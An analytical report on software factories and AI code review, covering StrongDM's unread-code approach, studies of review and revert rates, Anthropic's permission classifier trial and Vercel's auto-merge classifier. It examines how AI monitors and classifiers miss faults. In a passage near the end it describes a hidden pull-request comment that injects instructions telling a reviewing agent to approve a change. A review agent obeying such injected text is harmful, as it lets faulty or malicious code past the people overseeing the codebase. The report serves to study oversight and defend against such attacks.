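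The team mixes models from different companies. In February it preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for coding, with critiques from Anthropic's Opus. This probably removes some shared errors, though measuring how many would take experiments on models reviewing code. Outsiders can't tell from the log which model judges satisfaction, or whether it is related to the model that writes the code. The people who shape the scenarios are another safeguard, if they know the customers well and don't simply approve what a model has drafted.

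The copied services introduce errors of their own. If the copy of Okta closes an account instantly and the real Okta takes a minute, a product that works in testing could leave access open for that minute in real use. The critic who raised SQL injection thinks the copies only shift the problem from checking the product to checking the copies, because a wrong copy gives wrong test results. A former StrongDM customer in the same discussion doubted that anyone could build an accurate copy from documentation alone, or keep it up to date as the service changes.

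StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* answers the first of these doubts. The team checks each copy against the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour. This is sensible, and Taylor's use of client libraries gives it a firmer basis than documentation would. But the team can only find differences in the situations it tries, and libraries may not cover every unusual case. The team also has to repeat the check whenever the live service changes, and StrongDM hasn't published how often it does so or how many differences it finds.

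The method looks strongest where a result is quick to observe and plainly right or wrong, such as whether an employee got access. It is weaker where a flaw goes unnoticed until an attacker looks for it. Access management involves many cases of both kinds. Willison remarked that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

### A thousand dollars a day

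McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day per human engineer on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. He writes that a team that spends less has a factory with "room for improvement".

Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, assuming 20-day months. That is $240,000 a year, or $720,000 for three engineers. He finds the method much less interesting at that price, because only a company with very profitable products could afford it, and a competitor with coding agents might copy a new feature within hours. A $200-a-month subscription is enough for his own work, though he doesn't run simulated testers around the clock.

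The sum buys less than it seems to. A team of three that spent exactly the minimum and ran 3,000 scenarios an hour, day and night, would have about four cents for each run and nothing left for writing code. Cheaper models help. By September 2026, according to its log, the team had assigned bulk processing to a model chosen because it was "so cheap".

McCarthy's figure is a target, and StrongDM hasn't published what the team spends or what it gets for the money. The target is flawed because an agent stuck in a loop also uses a lot of tokens. A useful figure would be the cost of each working feature, including later repairs, compared with the cost of the same feature from a team that reads its code.

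### What people still decide

StrongDM's *Factory* limits human work to specifying intent and "systems-level correction". The latter presumably means changing the scenarios, tools or instructions when the agents keep making mistakes, without editing the code by hand. People therefore still choose the features, as at Shapiro's level 5, and decide what counts as satisfying a user. McCarthy doesn't describe a merge gate or explain who decides when to release.

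It is less clear how StrongDM schedules work. The log includes a role for "sprint planning", or planning the next short period of work. In September, two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each drafted a plan, and a model merged the points from both. StrongDM hasn't said publicly whether a person then approves the plan, and nothing it has published describes agents selecting features.

One commenter on Hacker News called the idea a sleight of hand, because people still write and maintain the specifications and scenarios, which have in effect become the code. The objection has some merit, since a scenario about dismissed employees is an instruction to a machine, and a careless one produces bad software just as careless code does. But a scenario is far shorter than the program that satisfies it, and nobody on the team reads how the agents handled the details it leaves out.

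### Evidence and later history

StrongDM has published its principles, its techniques and some of its software. It released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, as three detailed specification documents with no code, for readers to give to their own coding agents. It also published about 32,000 lines of code for CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories.

According to the public record, three people built StrongDM's elaborate system in a few months, but the company has not published satisfaction scores, defect counts, revert rates, security incidents or the number of customers who use what the factory makes. It also has not compared the method with ordinary development. A Hacker News commenter complained that people building such systems name their concepts at length but measure almost nothing, and the complaint is fair for StrongDM.

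Sources disagree about how important that software is to StrongDM. Stanford Law School emphasised that the factory was not a research prototype and that a security company was relying on it. Willison, who had met the team, wrote in the discussion on frontpage that StrongDM's AI research lab worked this way, but that it was "not (yet)" how the company built its core product. His account deserves more weight, and it means that StrongDM's long-standing customers weren't necessarily using unread code in February 2026.

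A month later, on 5 March, Delinea, which also sells access management software, completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Willison had heard that the sale was about the core business and had nothing to do with the lab. McCarthy has since left. An undated speaker biography on the conference site Sched describes him as founder and chief executive of Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". The StrongDM team's log of models was still being updated in late September, but it contains no results or confirmation that the two rules still apply.

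Some of the factory's work may have reached customers by then. The team lists an identity platform called StrongDM ID among its products, and Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, announced on 19 March that its keys would work with Delinea's platform and with StrongDM ID. Neither company has explained how it built or reviewed the version on sale. The joint product is for software factories and requires a person to touch a physical key before an agent can take a high-consequence step, such as releasing software to users. Delinea was selling this human checkpoint shortly after buying a team known for removing human code review. However, touching the key proves only that a person authorised the release, which they can do without reading the code.

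PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* says only a handful of companies have written publicly about working without anyone reading the code, and gives StrongDM as the example. At PostHog, agents write about 70% of the pull requests, and people still skim at least 80% of those.

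## How well do people and agents catch faults in code?

People who read agents' code before it merges may catch fewer faults than they think. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that companies should stop requiring people to read most of this code. His two main claims are that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost than people can, and that having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. He presents no new data, but several studies from 2026 can be used to test both claims.

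### Monperrus's argument

Code review as a formal practice goes back to a 1976 paper on inspections at IBM. Its usual goals are to find faults, keep code style consistent, spread knowledge among colleagues, and keep the team aware of how the codebase is changing. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and a pull request can wait more than a day for useful comments.

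Human reviewers are not especially good at finding faults. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found they rarely catch deep errors of logic and mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change. An agent can examine the changed lines together with the whole file, its history and the full set of tests, then write a correction and run the tests again. Agents can also enforce naming conventions and spread knowledge by writing an explanation of each change when it merges.

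Monperrus gives two reasons for calling human review of agents' code a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error, and a reviewer will probably approve them because they look right and pass the tests. Reviewers also can't keep up with the number of changes, so the queue grows and they start to rush.

His recommendation is milder than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code that a named person must legally answer for. An independent agent would review everything else and call in a person when it was unsure.

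Monperrus bases the first claim partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real bugs from open-source projects. The best scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but this evidence has a gap because each task begins with a description of what is wrong. A reviewer has no such description and often has to notice that something is missing. An agent that could repair the accounting company's export button after a clerk had reported leaked salaries might still have approved the original change.

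The claim about spreading knowledge is also doubtful. An agent can explain every change, but a team that merges thousands of changes a day won't read most of the explanations.

### How much people review now

On GitHub, one person usually handles an agent's pull request alone. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, the same person reviewed the agent's work and added code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and changed nothing.

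"Reviewed" has a loose meaning in these figures. Raida and Hou took their sample from AIDev, a public collection whose curated part contains 33,596 agent pull requests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only 24.2% of those received a formal review. Even if all of the formally reviewed pull requests were in Raida and Hou's sample, about two-thirds of the sample had no formal review. Many of the reviewers probably just commented on the pull request, merged it or closed it.

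The person who reviews an agent's code is often the one who gave the agent its task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. Review by one other person was rarer for agents' pull requests (4.6%) than for people's (18.7%). Developers who check their own agent's work can catch its coding mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch their own misunderstandings. For example, a developer who asks for a button that exports every column, forgetting that one column contains salaries, will probably approve a button that exports them.

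Changes merged at about the same rate whether one person or several people handled them. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida gives merge rates of 81.2% for one person and 80.3% for several. But single developers mostly worked on features while groups mostly worked on repairs, and merge rates don't measure how many faults either found.

Agents rarely had the authority to merge in this period. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests, mostly from the middle of 2025, and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of those before the merge. The other 21, or 0.07% of the total, had no recorded review.

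Agents decided at most 21 of the merges. A person may have switched on auto-merge, waived a rule for one change, or written a script that merges whatever passes the tests, and any of these would look the same in the log as an agent acting on its own authority. Vercel and Anthropic have since begun merging low-risk changes without human approval, so the share of merges that agents decide is probably higher now.

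Chung and Hassan also found that 76.5% of pull requests from OpenAI's agents went to a decision with no recorded review phase. GitHub's records can understate or overstate how much review took place. They don't show whether a developer read the code on her own computer before opening the pull request, and they don't distinguish a thirty-second glance from an hour of careful reading.

More recent figures suggest that review is declining mostly among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably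 account for much of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Even in early 2024, before agents came into use, colleagues reviewed only about half of this group's changes.

### Can human review keep up?

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, although the researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The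 total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This is close to what Monperrus predicts. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra changes got either an approval without comment or no human review.

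The study gives less support to his other reason, that people approve agents' code because it looks plausible. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers at this company apparently examined AI-written code at least as closely as other code when they had time to review it. The results don't show how many faults they found.

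The company may not be typical. It did not limit spending on AI tools. Many of its repositories were also new, and developers gained the most from AI in those. A company with older code might produce fewer extra changes and put less strain on its reviewers.

### What merge and revert rates show

If human review had been catching many serious faults, one would expect more reverts as review declined. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests per developer rose faster. The researchers also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%.

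These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are a poor measure of slower damage. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and they often fix the fault with a new change instead of undoing the whole original. The revert rate also leaves out security holes that nobody has found. If the export button leaked salaries for six months before a clerk mentioned it, the leak would not raise the revert rate for those six months.

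*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) directly compares reverts for agents and people. The data, also largely from AIDev, cover 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people working in some of the same projects. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
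| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Codex's pull requests were also the least likely to have a recorded review. Kraishan found review records for 5.4% of them, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Yet Codex had the fewest reverts, so it is hard to credit recorded reviews with keeping reverts down. Review may still be useful, because developers may have given Codex easier tasks or read its code before opening the pull request.

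The revert rates are rough estimates. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had altered most and searched later changes to that file for commit messages that looked like reverts. This method misses faults that developers removed under another description, and it may count the reversal of somebody else's change to the same file. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and companies have since replaced the agents they describe, so the ranking of products is now mainly of historical interest. A team that wants to know how often its agents' changes fail would have to count the failures itself.

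### Do changes fare worse when only agents review them?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Monperrus directly. In the study, developers merged 68.37% of pull requests that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176) and 45.20% of those where only review agents had commented (127 of 281). The researchers conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not replace them.

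The gap doesn't show that agent review causes changes to fail. A reviewer that stops a bad change has done its job, so a low merge rate might be a good sign. People also probably ignored some of these pull requests because they had already lost interest in them. If a maintainer abandons a project and a review bot then comments automatically on an agent's new pull request, the unmerged change lowers the merge rate for agent review, although no reviewer could have gotten it merged. About 20% of the pull requests with only agent reviews were still open, twice the share for those that only people reviewed.

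The comparison also covers only pull requests whose reviewers commented without formally approving or rejecting them. Several of the "agents" were security scanners, which have a much narrower job than a human reviewer. One scanner commented on 36 of the 98 rejected changes that only agents had reviewed.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that useless comments were to blame. In 60.2% of those 98 changes, fewer than a third of the comments concerned something that mattered, such as a crash or a security hole. However, the researchers didn't sort the comments on changes that merged, which might have been just as bad. They also cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from review agents. This is better evidence that the agents made too many useless comments, which is a problem because developers who have learned to ignore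 a bot will also ignore its serious warnings.

### Approval fatigue

People also stop paying attention when a tool asks for their approval too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and they agreed 97% of the time. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove they were careless.

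*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a plainly dangerous request. A research firm gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

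Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions.

The result doesn't transfer directly to code review. A permission request interrupts a person's other work, and the person has to decide whether a single command is safe to run now. A reviewer usually chooses when to start, has a description and test results, and judges whether a whole change does what somebody wanted. Claude Code's users seem to treat larger decisions differently. They reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may just need correcting more often.

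The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own company's database. To judge the 89%, a buyer also needs the rate of false alarms, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. The announcement does not include that rate for the trial.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the classifier is part of the product. Business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, so the company has an interest in persuading people to stop approving commands by hand. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

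Even with these reservations, the trial suggests that frequent approvals add little protection. People who have to approve every documentation fix may get into the habit of approving, and then approve the change to the salary table too. This supports the part of Monperrus's proposal that reserves human approval for risky changes, because people who review fewer changes can spend longer on each.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

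The case for replacing a human reviewer with an agent depends on which faults the agent misses as well as how many. Monperrus wants an independent agent to review what another agent wrote, and suggests having several agents agree before a change merges. How much a second reviewer adds depends on this calculation:

Share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

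Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the faults the first missed, so only 4 get through. If they mostly miss the same faults, the second might miss 19 of those 20. Each reviewer would still catch 80% when tested alone, so a company that tested them separately couldn't tell which pair was better.

A single reviewer that resembles the code's author has the same problem, as Stanford Law School pointed out about StrongDM's use of models to judge agents' work. Monperrus concedes that this could happen with security holes and recommends specialised security models for the final check. But these models may still share training data and tendencies with the code's author.

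A miss rate of 20% is realistic for some kinds of fault. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, identified 56 vulnerabilities in real code that GPT models had written for developers. Their summary, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, reports that GPT-4.1 detected 46 of them, GPT-5 detected 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45, so each model missed between 10 and 12. These totals don't show how many vulnerabilities all three missed. That number would probably be zero or one if their mistakes were unrelated, but it could be as high as 10 if they missed the same ones.

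These models are now old, and detection had already improved a great deal between October 2024 and September 2025. The researchers also used short pieces of code and found the vulnerabilities partly with automatic scanners. Vulnerabilities that scanners can't find, such as a rule that gives the wrong employee access, may be harder for models to find too.

In Anthropic's trial, people and the classifier judged the same commands, which gives a rare chance to measure the mistakes they share. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

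| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, people would have stopped 13.6%, or about 16, of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, but they stopped only 6. Apparently, most of the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people. Adding a tired person to check what the classifier let through would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110.

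An attacker can also create a blind spot through prompt injection, for example by hiding a comment in a pull request that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. If several reviewers are copies of the same model, they may all obey. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models succeeded while the classifier was running. Those were attempts to make an agent do things like leak data or commit fraud, so the results don't show how easily a hidden comment could get a bad change approved.

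Reviewers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same faults. A test runs the code, a scanner looks for known patterns, and a person may know that the finance team never lets junior clerks see salaries. An agent from a different company may also help, but there seems to be little public research on how often review agents miss the same faults. A company could measure this for its own reviewers by planting faults in a sample of changes, keeping those changes out of the product, and recording which faults each reviewer misses.

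## What happened when Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes?

Vercel, the web-hosting company, let low-risk changes to one of its largest repositories merge without a human reviewer, and it reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the company did this and gives more figures than most companies publish. Vercel sells the agent that approved the changes, so it has an interest in a good result.

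The repository is a monorepo, meaning it holds several products together, including Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up process, customer dashboards and internal tools. It receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve each one. On average, a pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. Vercel looked back at these reviews and found that people had approved over half of the changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

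Vercel argues that review combines alignment (agreeing on what to build and how) with verification (confirming that the result works). It believes that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI can do this well. The experiment therefore changed how code was merged, while people still decided what to build.

Phamous and colleagues call the old mandatory reviews "theater". That seems too strong, because a reviewer who carefully reads a sound change may have no comments. The five-minute approvals look like stronger evidence for their claim, though five minutes is plenty for checking a spelling correction.

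### How the classifier works

A classifier built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, reads each pull request's title, description and diff (the lines added and removed). It then assigns one of two labels.

| Label | Typical changes | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person must approve |
| Low risk | Page design, tests, documentation, reorganised code, features behind a switched-off flag | The agent approves |

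The model has to fill in a form by first copying lines from the diff as evidence, then giving its reasoning, listing what changed, and finally choosing the label. The order matters because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If it chose the label first, it could invent reasons to fit. Quoting the code also makes it harder for a harmless-sounding title such as "small fix" to hide a change to the login page.

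Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and any change to files with designated code owners needs human review. A person also reviews the change if the model fails or gives an unusable answer. Because the model reads text that an attacker could write, Vercel filters its input and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors.

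Each assessment costs about five cents, and the weekly bill is about $51. That implies roughly 940 assessments a week, or more than two per pull request, presumably because the classifier runs again when an author updates a change. Engineers who disagree with a label can click a link to report it, and if the classifier was wrong, the team adds the case to its tests.

The classifier estimates how much harm a change could do but doesn't check whether the change works. Vercel writes that an agent "reviews and merges" the low-risk changes, but it doesn't describe a model looking for faults in them. Automated tests presumably find most of the faults. If so, the experiment mainly tested what happens when a company drops a review and provides less evidence about replacing a human reviewer with an agent.

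### What if the classifier finds no evidence of risk?

Phamous and colleagues say they tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms, since a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review and a missed danger lets risky code through. They also say the classifier defaults to low risk when it can't find evidence of risk in the code. These policies favor opposite labels, but the classifier could follow both by choosing high risk whenever it finds a weak sign of danger and low risk only when it finds none.

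Even then, the default works poorly when the fault is missing code. Suppose an agent builds the export button but omits the check on whether the user is allowed to see salaries. The diff contains no suspicious line about permissions for the classifier to quote, so the classifier might well classify it as a page design change and approve it. A stricter rule would require positive evidence that a change is harmless, such as a diff that changes only colours, and would send everything else to a person.

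Vercel's published error rates don't show how cautious the classifier is, because they leave out doubtful cases such as reorganised code. The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data integrity changes high risk, compared with only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. In these categories, it misses dangers far more often than it raises false alarms. But changes to colours and spelling are easy to recognise as safe, and a tendency to raise false alarms would show up mostly in the doubtful cases.

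### Three phases and three reasons to stop

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, a kind of trial known as shadow mode, the classifier labelled every pull request while people still approved them all. The team compared the labels with its own judgments and spent about three weeks rewriting the model's instructions to reach the accuracy it wanted.

In the second phase, the agent posted each label and its reasoning as a comment so engineers could challenge them. In the third phase, the agent began approving low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied the branch protection rules. Authors could still ask a colleague for a review but no longer had to wait for one.

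Vercel decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. Setting limits beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but these limits were generous. The first was three times the usual revert rate of 1.7%. If it applied to the whole repository, and 200 of 400 weekly changes skipped review, Vercel would have had to revert about 14 more changes a week than usual to reach it, or about 7% of the unreviewed changes. The results section uses a stricter limit of 1% for unreviewed changes, but exceeding that limit isn't listed as a condition for stopping.

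Vercel also gives inconsistent figures for the usual number of rollbacks. It describes its limit of 7.2 a week as three times the usual number, which would make the usual number 2.4, but it later gives 2.8. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because rollbacks fell.

### Faster merges and fewer reviews

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
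| Pull requests per active author each week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Pull requests per reviewer each week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes approved with little or no scrutiny | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| Rollbacks each week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Unreviewed changes took a median of half an hour to merge, against 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. The typical saving was therefore under two hours, and the old 29-hour average probably came from a minority of changes that waited for days. The peak merging time moved from the afternoon to 6–10 p.m. Vercel sees this as engineers merging when they finish their work, but it also means more changes go in when fewer colleagues are around to notice a problem.

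Vercel says that an agent merges 58% of all pull requests in the repository without a human reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Of the 1,184 low-risk changes it counted, only 671 (57%) skipped review. Since a person must review every high-risk change, the share of all changes that skipped review must have been lower. If a fifth of changes were high risk, it would have been about 45%. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may apply only to low-risk changes.

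The figures on high-risk changes give some support to the idea that people review better when they have less to review. Reviewers reached large, risky changes sooner and raised security concerns more than four times as often. However, the agent had also begun telling them which changes were risky and why, and those warnings alone could have prompted the extra concerns. About one in eight high-risk changes still got hardly any scrutiny.

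The drop in rollbacks is too small to read much into. Over four weeks, rollbacks would fall from about 11 to 8. None of the rollbacks came from a change the agent had approved. One followed an incident caused by a change to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

Phamous and colleagues say the classifier "caught the dangerous change, but the human let it through". This gives the classifier too much credit, because it only had to recognise a risky kind of change, while the reviewer had to find the actual fault. Still, the incident shows that reviewers don't always stop the dangerous changes sent to them.

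### Were the unreviewed changes as safe?

No reverts among 671 changes doesn't mean that the true revert rate is zero. Phamous and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.6%, using the Wilson interval, a common method of estimating a range for a rate. The method keeps every possible true rate *p* that is close enough to the observed rate, where close enough means within *z* standard errors, and the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With an observed rate of zero, the highest rate that qualifies is the one for which

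*p* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

Upper limit = *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

Here *n* is 671 and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The limit is therefore 3.84 ÷ 674.84, or 0.57%. At 200 unreviewed changes a week, a revert rate of 0.57% would mean about one revert a week.

Vercel compares the 671 unreviewed changes with the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two of which it reverted (0.39%). These figures don't show that review made changes worse, because if review had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. The chance that the first would is 513 ÷ 1,184, and the chance that the second would too is 512 ÷ 1,183, which multiply to 0.19 (Fisher's exact test).

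The comparison also can't show that review was useless. If skipping review had doubled a change's risk of needing a revert, both reverts would still have fallen among the reviewed changes about 8% of the time, and statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they rule something out. Vercel's statement that skipping review "made no measurable difference" is accurate, but with only two reverts, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

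Engineers also chose whether to ask for a review, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that problem. They would probably merge a corrected heading straight away but might ask a colleague to look at reorganised sign-up code, so the unreviewed changes were probably safer to begin with. To measure the effect of review, Vercel would have had to decide at random which low-risk changes needed it.

Reviewers commented on about 30% of the low-risk changes that authors voluntarily submitted for review, or roughly 150. They formally asked for corrections on 0.9% of all low-risk changes, which is at most about 11. Some of those requests may have been matters of taste, but any real fault a reviewer caught before the merge would not have appeared in the revert rate, and authors who skipped review lost that chance to catch faults.

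Vercel doesn't say how many of the 671 changes were written by agents, or how many had a person who understood the code. Vercel's *Agent responsibly*, published a week earlier, tells engineers that putting their name on a pull request means they have read it and know what it does. If staff followed this rule, each of their unreviewed changes was still read by one person, its author. In that case, the experiment shows that Vercel could often do without a second human reader. If agents managed development fully, no person would read the changes, and no human author could judge when to ask for help.

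### Faults that don't lead to a revert

Some faults take a long time to appear. Vercel gives the example of a cache, a store of temporary data, whose entries never expire. It passes the tests and works well at first, then grows until the database holding it fails. By then, engineers might fix the problem without reverting the change. Vercel also describes a database query that works in testing but reads every row in the real product. This slows the page, but customers might just put up with it.

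The experiment probably didn't run long enough to reveal many faults that take time to appear. At about 400 pull requests a week, 1,184 low-risk changes are perhaps three to six weeks of work. Vercel doesn't say how long it followed each change after merging, whereas Kraishan's comparison of agents and people used a 90-day follow-up.

Vercel treats features behind a switched-off flag as low risk, which is reasonable when they merge because no customer can reach them. They also can't cause a visible fault while the flag is off, so they make the revert rate look better. Unless another rule requires a review when somebody turns the flag on, the code could then reach every customer without a second person having read it.

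Security holes may stay hidden even longer. If the repository gets 20 security changes a week, a classifier that catches 92% of them would label the other 1.6 low risk, or about 83 a year. Most would be sound, code owners would still have to review some, and a few authors would ask for a review anyway. But if one in 50 contained a serious hole and nobody reviewed it, the company would merge one or two such holes a year. The trial was much too short to measure how often this happens.

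A better measure would count faults regardless of how they were found or what the team did about them. In March 2026 Vercel said it was working on such a measure, which compares the defects in its code with those that reach the running product, but the experiment's results don't include it.

### Outside the first repository

Vercel decided that the new process still met its audit requirements, made it permanent for the monorepo, and began introducing it in other repositories with the same three phases. It doesn't appear to have published results from those repositories. GitHub has since made a similar arrangement easier to set up. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number of approvals, although the option is off by default.

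Vercel has kept human review for at least one important project, the AI SDK, a free toolkit for building AI applications that developers download over 20 million times a week. According to *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026), a person still approves and merges every change, though agents write 25% to 35% of the pull requests that the team merges and closed over 75% of the issues closed in July 2026.

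One example began on 24 July, when a user asked for a way to exclude websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent classified the request as a feature, and another confirmed that the toolkit lacked this feature and wrote a specification. A third wrote the code and tested it by blocking Wikipedia. A review agent found no concerns, rated the risk of side effects as low and approved the change. Grammel still read the code before merging it.

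Grammel and Dodds say the toolkit needs extra caution because many applications depend on it. Strangers can also propose changes that don't suit the project, so a reviewer has to consider alignment as well as verification. Riskier changes still get more human attention. A new feature that other programs will rely on gets a deep review, while a documentation fix gets a quick look. In the monorepo, by contrast, a documentation fix can merge without anyone but its author looking at it.

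## How do Anthropic and other companies decide which changes need a person?

The team behind Claude Code sorts every change into one of three risk tiers, which require approval from zero, one or two people. Vercel uses its two labels in a similar way, but at Anthropic assigning the tier is only one of nine stages between an engineer's computer and the customer. The team aims for the "minimum amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents", according to *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a company post by Wang (2026) with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt.

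Human time here includes time spent repairing faults as well as reviewing. @IT reports that the team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. The team also watches the revert and incident rates, because if they rise, the time people save on reviewing is only going to repairs. The team's goal, which is still short of full delegation, is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

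### Nine stages

Suppose the accounting software company copied this process for its export button, and the agent that wrote the button left out the check on who may see salaries.

Most of the checking happens before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program, compares screenshots with the design, and has to show the results. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work in progress, then reads the diff. Boris Cherny estimates Claude's final results are two to three times better when it can check its own work. In the example, the button appears in the right place and exports the right rows, so the agent would probably find nothing wrong.

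The required automated tests come next and cover style rules, data types, each operating system and the packaging of the finished program. Any failure blocks the merge. The tests would catch the leak only if someone had already written one for it.

Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, checking the diff against the whole repository and the stated purpose of the change. An agent might notice here that all the company's other exports check permissions and this one doesn't. Other agents vote on each finding, and only those with enough votes appear as comments, labelled "Important", "Nit" (a trivial point) or "Pre-existing" (a fault older than the change). Each comment blocks the merge until somebody fixes the problem or gives a reason for leaving it. Voting reduces false alarms, but it could also discard a real fault that only one agent understood.

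A separate security review follows, and its open findings also block the merge. This is probably the best chance of catching the leak.

Only then does the question of human approval arise. A classifier reads the change and assigns a tier.

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for staff only, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
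| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caches, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

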